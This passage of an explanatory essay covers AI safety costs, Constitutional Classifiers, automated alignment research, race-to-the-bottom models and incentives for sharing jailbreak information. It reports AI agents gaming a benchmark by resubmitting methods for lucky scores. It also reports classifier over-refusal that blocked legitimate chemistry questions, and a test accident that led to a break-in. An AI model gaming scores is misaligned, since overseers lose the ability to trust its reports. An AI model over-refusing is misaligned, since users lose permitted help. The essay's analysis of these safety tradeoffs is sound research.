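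The tax also varies by task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tested a form of preference training on three tasks. The model kept its ability to extract information from text and lost about 3.5 points on a task that required structured output, but its performance on a routing task collapsed. The order of the losses roughly matched how closely each task's format was tied to the style the training rewarded. Because it tested only three tasks, the paper does not claim that this explains the differences.

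An overall score can hide losses of this kind. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) varied the strength of preference training in Mistral-7B. At the setting where the model scored best on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, it did badly on separate tests of logic. In Llama-2-7B, higher scores on the measure the training was meant to improve correlated with weaker logic (−0.91 over 13 settings). Both models have about 7 billion parameters, so Bai and colleagues' results suggest that they would lose more capability from such training than a frontier model would.

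*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which is too strong given what Bai and colleagues found. The survey also reports that known remedies reduce the loss without fully removing it, which fits their experiments better. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), drawing on earlier research, similarly describes the tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative. Developers can't assume that safety training causes no loss, but much of the loss seems to depend on how well they do the training.

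### What a filter costs

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, which makes them a good test of the other two costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. The developers write a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, it may explain school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generates large numbers of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and the developers train two smaller models, the classifiers, to tell them apart. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through.

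An early prototype of the classifiers was very hard to defeat but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted how readily the classifiers flagged text, and built them from a model that needed less computing. In automated tests, the improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It needed 23.7% more computing than the model without classifiers and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

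*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented the successor a year later. Its main classifier reads the request and the answer together, since an answer can look harmless without the question. This is more reliable but takes more computing, so the system first screens conversations with a probe, a simple formula that estimates whether a conversation is harmful from the internal numbers the language model produces as it writes. The model has already computed those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The probe can flag conversations on weak evidence, because a false alarm only triggers a second check.

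Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0's traffic. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The table converts both generations' figures into more concrete amounts.

| | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Total computing for work that takes the model alone 100 units | 123.7 units | about 101 units |
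| Refusals due to the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Refusals per ten million queries | 38,000 | 5,000 |

At the prototype's 44% refusal rate, the same ten million queries would have produced 4.4 million refusals. The first classifiers' computing overhead was close to the roughly 20% that OpenAI estimates for its monitoring, though monitoring is a different kind of safeguard.

The new design probably accounts for only part of the fall from 38,000 refusals to 5,000. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design with updated settings, it refused only 7,300 queries in ten million (0.073%). Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from better settings or a different mix of traffic. An intermediate version of the new system refused fewer queries than the final one, about 3,600 in ten million, but needed eight times as much computing. The researchers accepted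 some extra refusals to use much less computing.

The refusal figures are also approximate. The 2025 figure represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the table treats conversations and queries as equivalent. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, and therefore correctly refused. An average also doesn't show which users are refused more often. Sharma and colleagues found that the first classifiers caused a more noticeable rise in refusals for questions about chemistry, so they affected chemists more than people who want help with an essay.

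The new filter has lower overhead than the old one and is no weaker. People whom Anthropic invited to attack the new system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. The rate for the new system is uncertain because it rests on a single success, and Anthropic ran all these tests itself. The results are still more convincing than the evidence from 2025, when people spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that refused 44% of traffic, while the version with lower overhead had faced only automated tests.

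### Can more capable models make AI safer?

Capability may also improve safety. A model that reasons about a request is more likely to notice that the request is dangerous. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compared how well 32 models withstood attacks, and the three safest all reason before they answer. However, two of the three came from OpenAI, so the result may partly reflect that company's safety training. The paper also found, as Huang and colleagues had, that further training can weaken a model's safety.

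A capable model can also do safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this work to agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to fix ten kinds of failure in small public models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and looked at the score before trying again. For each safety benchmark, with scores running from 0 to 1, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

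(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check was fairly lenient, because a method could pass if it caused losses small enough to be statistical noise or damaged any other skill. The result is good evidence that the methods do little harm in the three tested areas, but it doesn't show that they do none.

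Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for fixing seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could choose the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on ability, which suggests that it is hard to predict which safety fixes will damage something else.

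In a further experiment, the team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found some 2,400 training examples that raised Opus 4.8's safety score to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. The score covers only the ten failures, so Sonnet 5 had not reproduced everything that Anthropic's training does. But if a model can do this much for its successor, safety work might keep up with capability better than if people had to do all of it.

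There are reasons for caution. The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only during tasks that take a model several days. Testing fixes for these failures would be slow, and capability might improve faster than the fixes.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that much alignment research has no benchmark and its results are hard for people to judge. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The developer would wrongly believe that its next model was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures that already had good tests,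 so we can infer little from their success about the harder cases.

### Do safety scores measure safety?

All these results depend on the tests, and many safety tests may really measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Safetywashing*. They used a statistical method to combine 26 chat models' scores on a range of ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on each safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 means the two rankings almost match, and one near −1 means more capable models do worse on safety.

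| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
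| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report how closely it correlates with capability.

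This weakens one common argument that safety and capability are complementary. Higher TruthfulQA scores among better models may show only that those models know more facts. More capable models did worse on some of the other benchmarks, flattering users more and knowing more that could help someone build a weapon. Correlations across models are also imperfect evidence, because the developers of the most capable models may spend the most on safety, which would make capability look safer than it is. The study covers models available in 2024, and some of the correlations may have changed since then.

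The objection is weaker when researchers compare versions of the same model. InstructGPT began with the same abilities as GPT-3, so a larger model cannot explain why people preferred it. But their preference is mostly evidence that InstructGPT was more useful, and only partly evidence that it was safer. Chen and colleagues also compared each model with its own earlier version, and several of the ten failures they studied, such as flattery and jailbreaks, do not go away as models become more capable. The objection does not much weaken their results or those for Constitutional Classifiers. But a filter that requires 1% more computing shows only that a safety measure can add little to the computing a model needs, not that it makes the model more capable.

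The best evidence that safety training can add to capability is still the gain that Bai and colleagues found in large models, because they measured harmlessness separately, with people who were trying to provoke the model. But they compared the benchmark scores of their helpful and harmless models with those of models that had received neither kind of training, so the gain may have come entirely from learning to be helpful. Measuring how harmlessness training alone affects capability requires comparing a helpful and harmless model with one trained only to be helpful. Bai and colleagues trained both kinds, and *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up study, notes that the helpful and harmless model in those experiments was significantly less harmful than the one trained only to be helpful. A developer that published the benchmark scores, computing costs and refusal rates of such a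 pair at frontier scale would do more to settle the question than another comparison with a model that had neither kind of training.

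## Does competition push firms to spend less on safety?

Even a cheap safeguard can lose money for the company that pays for it, because its rivals receive part of the benefit. Suppose that five developers sell similar models, and that a safety programme costs $20 million to run. The programme is worth $10 million to each of the five, because it reduces the risk of a scandal that would hurt them all. The industry gains $50 million, but the developer that spent $20 million gets back only $10 million. If all five run the programme, each gains $30 million after costs, but a developer that drops out while the other four continue gains $40 million. All five therefore have a reason to drop out, and if they all do, none of them gains anything.

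Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that AI companies could face a collective action problem. Beyond the expense of testing, a company that tests for longer may lose customers, staff and data to whoever releases first. If one company speeds up by cutting its safety work, its rivals can expect to fall behind, so they cut theirs too. They all end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with riskier products.

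Drug companies also want to be first, yet they don't usually race in this way. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for their failures. These pressures are weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and many of the people it might harm are not customers. Even strict regulation can fail. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The argument also depends on firms gaining an advantage by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

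### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

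A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by enmity:

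s = lead / e, up to a maximum of 1.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the leader wins with a safety of 0.3, equal to its lead, and the probability of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose a safety of 0.4 instead, its score would fall to 0.4, and the second team could beat it with a safety of just under 0.1. The second team would prefer that almost 10% chance of success to the leader's victory, which is worth nothing to it. When the leader's safety is 0.3, the second team can draw level only by taking no precautions, and a win would then mean certain disaster, so it has no reason to try.

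If the second team's capability rises to 0.7, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the probability of disaster rises to 90%. This happens because the leader has less room for precautions before its rival is tempted to overtake it, not because either team has become more reckless by temperament or worse at its job. Reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers the probability of disaster to 40% with the wider gap and 80% with the narrower one.

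These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions always causes a disaster and that the race ends with one winner. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, which looks more like the record so far. Still, the model gives a clear reason to expect stronger pressure to spend less on safety when the leading companies are closely matched.

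### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is about how the teams' knowledge of capabilities affects the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, even its own, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows the capabilities of all the teams. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

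| Teams | Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, the danger grows as teams know more about capability. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning, and cutting its precautions would spoil a win it might have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by gambling. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experimental result in the same direction, as its title indicates. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, because two strong teams that can see they are nearly level will both cut their precautions. Two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be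 weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous here than each team knowing only its own capability.

This order can change. When there is less enmity and capability matters less, as in the second row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than either in this model, though a company can hardly avoid knowing something about its own abilities.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that the result also depends on luck. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and gave the weaker performer some chance of winning. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

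1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures how decisive a lead is. With m at 1, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time. With m at 10, it wins about 73% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one.

In the plotted case, which assumed high enmity, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. Below that, a small advantage is worth too little to justify cutting precautions. Public knowledge can also help, because a state that knows it is far behind may stop competing, whereas it might gamble if it had to guess.

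Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, so accurate information might have prevented much of the rush. In the other case, accurate information sped up the race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a small Soviet lead in satellites, and the United States hurried to launch its own four months later. These cases help explain the mechanism, but the researchers selected them as illustrations, so they are weak evidence that the mechanism is common.

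Frontier developers publish benchmark scores whenever they release a model, so they already know roughly how close they are to one another. That knowledge is more dangerous if a small lead would be decisive. Customers can quickly switch between chatbots, which suggests that a lead in ordinary products is not very decisive. A lead in automating AI research could be decisive if it let one company improve its models much faster than the others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models rival states, similarly finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage. In its model, states are more inclined to race when they are certain that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, can be built.

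### Telling rivals how far ahead you are, or how to defend themselves

In both models, "information" means knowledge of capability, or how far ahead each competitor is. Neither model includes safety knowledge, such as a working defence against a jailbreak. Each team chooses its own level of safety, and each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. Nothing one team learns can reduce that loss for another team or make the other team's precautions more effective. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that developers should keep safety knowledge to themselves.

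Emery-Xu and colleagues' term "safety sharing" is misleading here, because it refers to how much the loser's own precautions affect the overall risk. If both sides test dangerous technology, the loser can cause a disaster too. In their model, both sides then take fewer precautions, because each receives less of the benefit of its own care. This is relevant to AI, where several companies run powerful models at once, but it doesn't show what happens when one of them sends the others a better filter.

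A small change to *Racing to the Precipice* shows what might happen. Suppose that shared methods lower the cost of precautions, so that a team's score is c − ks, with k below 1. Working through the same equilibrium gives

s = lead / (k × e).

In the first example, with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1, halving the cost of safety (k = 0.5) raises the winner's safety from 0.3 to 0.6 and cuts the probability of disaster from 70% to 40%. The benefit shrinks, though, if the shared material also helps the second team catch up. If the lead falls from 0.3 to 0.15, the winner's safety returns to 0.3. A developer can probably share a description of an attack without helping rivals catch up if it leaves out the abilities of an unreleased model. But a detailed account of how the model carried out the attack may reveal the developer's progress to rivals.

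Armstrong and colleagues suggest, though not as a result of their model, that sharing might also reduce enmity, and they warn that secrecy about capabilities can interfere with trust. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) includes a form of sharing in its model. A laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. This is closer to a trade in capability than to an exchange of defences, but it shows that rivals can sometimes keep such a bargain without an outside enforcer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, however, greater risk-taking can offset measures that make a technology safer. For example, a developer with a better filter might respond by releasing a more dangerous model.

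### When caution becomes rational

A race to the bottom is not inevitable. Askell and colleagues set out when a company would choose to be careful, using a game in which two companies each either develop responsibly or cut corners. Let p be the probability that the first company gives to the other being careful. The first company should be careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

A firm's payoff is *a* if it and its rival are both careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners.

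As an invented example, suppose a company's payoff is 8 if both companies are careful (a), 1 if only it is careful (b), 10 if only it cuts corners (c) and 3 if both cut corners (d). Cutting corners is then the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both companies would prefer that both be careful. If fines and lost customers reduce c from 10 to 6, being careful becomes the better choice once the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If joint safety research also reduces the disadvantage of being careful alone, raising b from 1 to 2, that threshold falls to about 33%.

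Trust therefore matters, but how much a company needs depends on the other values. Askell and colleagues recommend joint research on safety and security, partly because it can reduce both what a company loses by being careful alone and the temptation to exploit a careful rival. They also recommend letting outsiders see more of what each company does, which could raise p. They cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, as an example of successful self-regulation. The institute has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can punish nuclear operators that ignore it.

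*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing firms, also finds that visibility matters. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if, and only if, its rivals stop. If the firms can't reliably see whether the others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will give up first.

### Is there a race to the top?

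Anthropic has long argued that competition can improve safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as an attempt to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. If customers, staff or governments reward the safest company, its rivals have a reason to copy it.

There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. However, governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so the companies might have written them without Anthropic's example. These frameworks were also fairly easy to adopt, since a company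 could publish one without delaying its upcoming releases.

Anthropic's promise to pause training, which it withdrew in February 2026, was a more expensive commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the equilibrium in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. It also casts some doubt on the idea of a race to the top, because the company most associated with that idea had decided that it could not keep its strictest promise while its rivals were close.

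The models' predictions were too pessimistic, though, since both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training that year without waiting for anyone else. Both companies had evidence of problems in their own systems and stood to suffer if they ignored it. Competition seems to have discouraged long, open-ended pauses without ruling out short ones.

### The proposal to pace development

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that the whole industry should slow down. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he had seen little sense in a slowdown when others proposed one in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. He now thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment.

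His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including office badges and company laptops. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states, starting with bans on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. The hardest agreement would limit how fast models can build improved versions of themselves, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

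The first step addresses the problem in *Racing to Ruin* that firms can't see whether their rivals have really slowed down. An evaluator could confirm that a company follows its safety rules without revealing how capable its next model is. But if the evaluator's reports also showed how close each company was to the lead, they could add to the pressure that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

Amodei's rivals responded quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four largest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also agreed to bring in outside evaluators and said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the plan to his own proposal for a standards body that would test models before release and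 could coordinate a slowdown. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" and had earlier suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Such reviews could find flaws but would also show each company how far the others had got.

Public agreement may still have some value. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of frontier companies signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In Askell and colleagues' terms, it could raise p. But The Decoder notes that the signatories disagreed with one another, and that one of them, a Google employee, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

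Companies' actions are better evidence than their endorsements, but so far there are few actions to examine. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed in mid-September that no company had named a model it would delay as part of the plan, or said how long a delay should be. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, but it did so because of the model's test results. Musk also qualified his support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they developed. Holding it back would protect the public from some misuse, but would not prevent accidents during internal tests, such as the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

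Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow it. A limit on the rate of progress could help a leader keep its position. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, while OpenAI had said it would delay its own share sale until at least the following year so that it could continue its safety work. These facts don't refute Amodei's argument, but they give his competitors a reason to want an outside body to set the pace. Vance compared the companies' requests for regulation to "a bit of a Trojan horse".

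Amodei moved further towards binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Unlike a promise, a legal requirement would mean that a company holding back a dangerous model no longer had to trust its domestic rivals to do the same. Such a law would not bind developers in China, which is why his third step is the hardest.

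## Why would rivals gain from sharing what they know about attacks?

A developer can learn from its rivals without having to trust them to slow down development. If Google tells OpenAI about a new jailbreak, OpenAI can try it on its own models the same day and fix any weakness it finds. Google loses little by sharing unless the description also reveals something about Google's unreleased models.

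Rival developers gain from sharing what they know about attacks because they face many of the same attackers. Developing a new method takes time, so an attacker who has one that works will usually reuse it, with another provider if necessary. An attacker can also split a job between two providers, asking one model for malicious code and another for the email that will deliver it, so that neither company sees much to worry about. Some jailbreaks also work on several models, and researchers have found that this is more likely when the models process text in similar ways. But each developer can search only its own records, and a pattern that would be obvious across several companies may look like a few odd requests to any one of them.

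Sharing may also make attacks take more work, because an attacker who has to change his methods after every detection gets less use out of each one. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) quotes an executive at the security company CrowdStrike who claimed that an attacker caught on one machine has to scrap all of his offensive infrastructure. That would be true only if the news reached his other targets quickly, and the paper's measurements suggest that it often doesn't.

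### How much more can six firms see?

Suppose that each of six developers detects 30% of the types of attack in circulation, and that their detections are independent, so that knowing what one developer has caught tells us nothing about what another has caught. Any one of them misses a given type with probability 0.7. If n developers pool what they know, the share of attack types that at least one of them has detected is

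1 − 0.7ⁿ.

One developer covers 30%, three together cover 65.7%, and all six cover 88.2%. Each new member adds less than the one before, from 21 percentage points for the second to 5 for the sixth, so a small group gets most of the benefit.

If all six developers detect the same 30%, however, pooling adds nothing. Real companies are somewhere in between. Two developers that train their filters on the same public collection of jailbreaks will probably miss many of the same attacks, while a developer that sells mainly to programmers may see different attacks from one that sells mainly to schools. Sharing is therefore most valuable to companies that have the same weaknesses but notice different attacks.

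A developer with more users probably sees more attacks, and so has less to learn from the others. If one of the six detects 60% of attacks and the others still detect 30% each, the group detects 93.3%. The large developer gains 33 percentage points from joining, and each of the others gains 63. It might reasonably feel that it is helping its competitors more than they are helping it, even though joining would cut the share of attacks it misses from 40% to 6.7%.

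These figures count types of attack and don't measure the harm they do. A developer that knows about a jailbreak also still has to find a way to block it.

### Why a firm might take and not give

Now suppose that a developer loses 2 units of value by sharing, through staff time, legal review and the risk of embarrassment, and that each of the five other developers gains 1 unit from what it shares. Each contribution gives the others 5 units in total, more than the 2 the contributor loses, so the industry as a whole gains from every contribution. If all six share, each gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. But a developer that withholds while the others share gains 5 and loses nothing.

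A developer is better off by 2 if it withholds, whatever the others do. If all six reason this way, nobody shares and nobody gains. Economists call this free riding, and the same problem arose with the $20 million safety programme that no single developer wanted to pay for.

One remedy is to give information only to those who contribute. The table shows what a developer gets under each rule.

| Other developers sharing | It shares | It withholds, and anyone can receive | It withholds, and only contributors receive |
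|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the contributors-only rule, a developer should share if it expects at least three others to share, but does better to stay out if it expects only one other to. The rule can therefore sustain an existing working group but can't start one, because the first few members lose money until others join. An industry body or a government could help by paying some of the early costs.

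The rule also requires someone to judge what counts as a contribution, because a member could submit old or trivial jailbreaks to keep its access. A member that reports nothing for a month may have faced no attacks, missed them or hidden them. Excluding a developer also makes its users less safe. There may be millions of them, and attackers have good reason to move to whichever company knows least about their methods.

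### Does sharing make firms spend less on security?

In the table, developers only decide whether to share. In practice, they also decide how much to spend on finding attacks, and the information they receive from others may change how much they spend. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) examined this in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. At the time, the US government was encouraging companies to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which firms in the same sector exchange threat information.

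In their model, each of two firms chooses its security spending x to make its total expected cost as small as possible. That cost is

P(x, y) × L + x,

where L is what the firm would lose in a breach and P is the probability of one. The probability depends on the firm's own spending and on y, the part of the other firm's spending that benefits it through sharing. If the other firm spends 8 and shares a quarter of what it learns, y is 2.

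In the simplest case, shared knowledge replaces a firm's own spending dollar for dollar. Suppose that each of two firms would spend 10 on its own, and that each shares half of what it learns. In equilibrium, each spends 6.67 and receives the equivalent of 3.33 from the other, for the same total of 10. Sharing cuts both firms' security spending by a third without making either firm safer.

Other assumptions about P give different results. The second and third rows below use two formulas from Gordon and colleagues, each with a loss of 100. The third row's figures are also theirs, and the second row assumes that each firm shares three quarters of what it learns.

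| How shared knowledge works | Spending without sharing | Spending with sharing | Chance of a breach without sharing | Chance of a breach with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the firm's own spending exactly | 10 | 6.67 | Same | Same |
| Multiplies the effect of the firm's own spending | 9 | 4 | 10% | 5% |
| Reduces risk, but the firm's own spending had been unusually effective | 1.70 | 1.56 | 0.185% | 0.194% |

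In the third row, the firm cuts its spending so much that it becomes slightly less safe. It is still better off, because it saves 0.14 on security while its expected loss rises by only about 0.01. Gordon and colleagues proved that enforced sharing always lowers each firm's total expected cost, and that neither firm spends more than before, provided that shared knowledge doesn't make a firm's own spending more productive.

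Their proof leaves out harm to anyone outside the group, such as a hospital attacked with the help of a jailbreak. A developer that cut its own monitoring because rivals sent it useful warnings could save money while making the public less safe. To prevent this, a sharing arrangement might need minimum standards for each member's own work.

In the model, firms also have a more surprising reason to withhold information. Sending it costs nothing, yet if the firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. When one firm sends more, the other needs to spend less on its own security, so it learns less and has less to send back. Both firms can foresee this, and each does better by keeping its knowledge to itself and hoping the other shares.

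Gordon and colleagues propose a remedy in which each member pays for the others' losses and receives a fixed subsidy in return. Suppose a breach would cost firm B $10 million and would have a 5% chance of happening if both firms shared fully and spent the right amount. Firm A would always receive $500,000, and would pay $10 million if a breach occurred. With full sharing, firm A would break even on average. If it withheld a warning and the probability rose to 8%, it would lose an average of $300,000.

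This gives each firm the right incentive in theory, but the sharing body would have to verify every loss and know how likely each breach would have been under ideal behaviour, which nobody can calculate for a frontier model. OpenAI also seems unlikely to agree to pay Google whenever someone jailbreaks Gemini. Their account of the problem has held up better than their proposed solution. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their companies notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% notified an ISAC.

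### When security wins customers

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about spending. In their model, two firms sell competing products, choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. When one firm shares or invests more, the other responds by doing more of both.

The difference comes from the customers. Gordon and colleagues treat security only as a way to avoid losses, while Gal-Or and Ghose assume that it also increases sales. In their model, a firm's demand changes by

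its own investment − part of its rival's investment + the benefit of what its rival shares − the cost of leaks.

The second term accounts for customers who may switch to a rival that looks safer. The third reflects customers' greater confidence in a firm that learns from others' experience. The last is the business a firm loses if its own admissions become public. Such leaks are a realistic worry. In 2003, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT, the US centre to which companies report software flaws, and posted the details of a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product on a public mailing list.

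Gal-Or and Ghose found that firms gain more from sharing security information when their products are close substitutes. Such firms tend to undercut each other's prices, but better security raises demand for both products, which lets both firms charge more. Some of the gain therefore comes from customers paying higher prices, although they also get a more secure product.

Larger firms gain more in this model because they earn the extra margin on more sales. The largest developer gained least in the coverage example, which counted only the attacks each developer learned about. A company like Google could have little to learn from a smaller rival and still profit from belonging to a group that reassures its customers.

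Whether rivals gain from sharing depends on whether it reassures customers. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share nothing if a rival's sharing does not increase their own demand. People who use chatbots at home seem unlikely to choose one because its developer exchanges threat data, since many already use AI they say they don't trust. A bank that reviews a supplier's security before signing a contract might well ask about it. So Gal-Or and Ghose's more hopeful model probably fits sales to large businesses, and Gordon and colleagues' model probably fits most other sales. Neither paper tests its model against data on what companies did.

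### What withholding cost the banks

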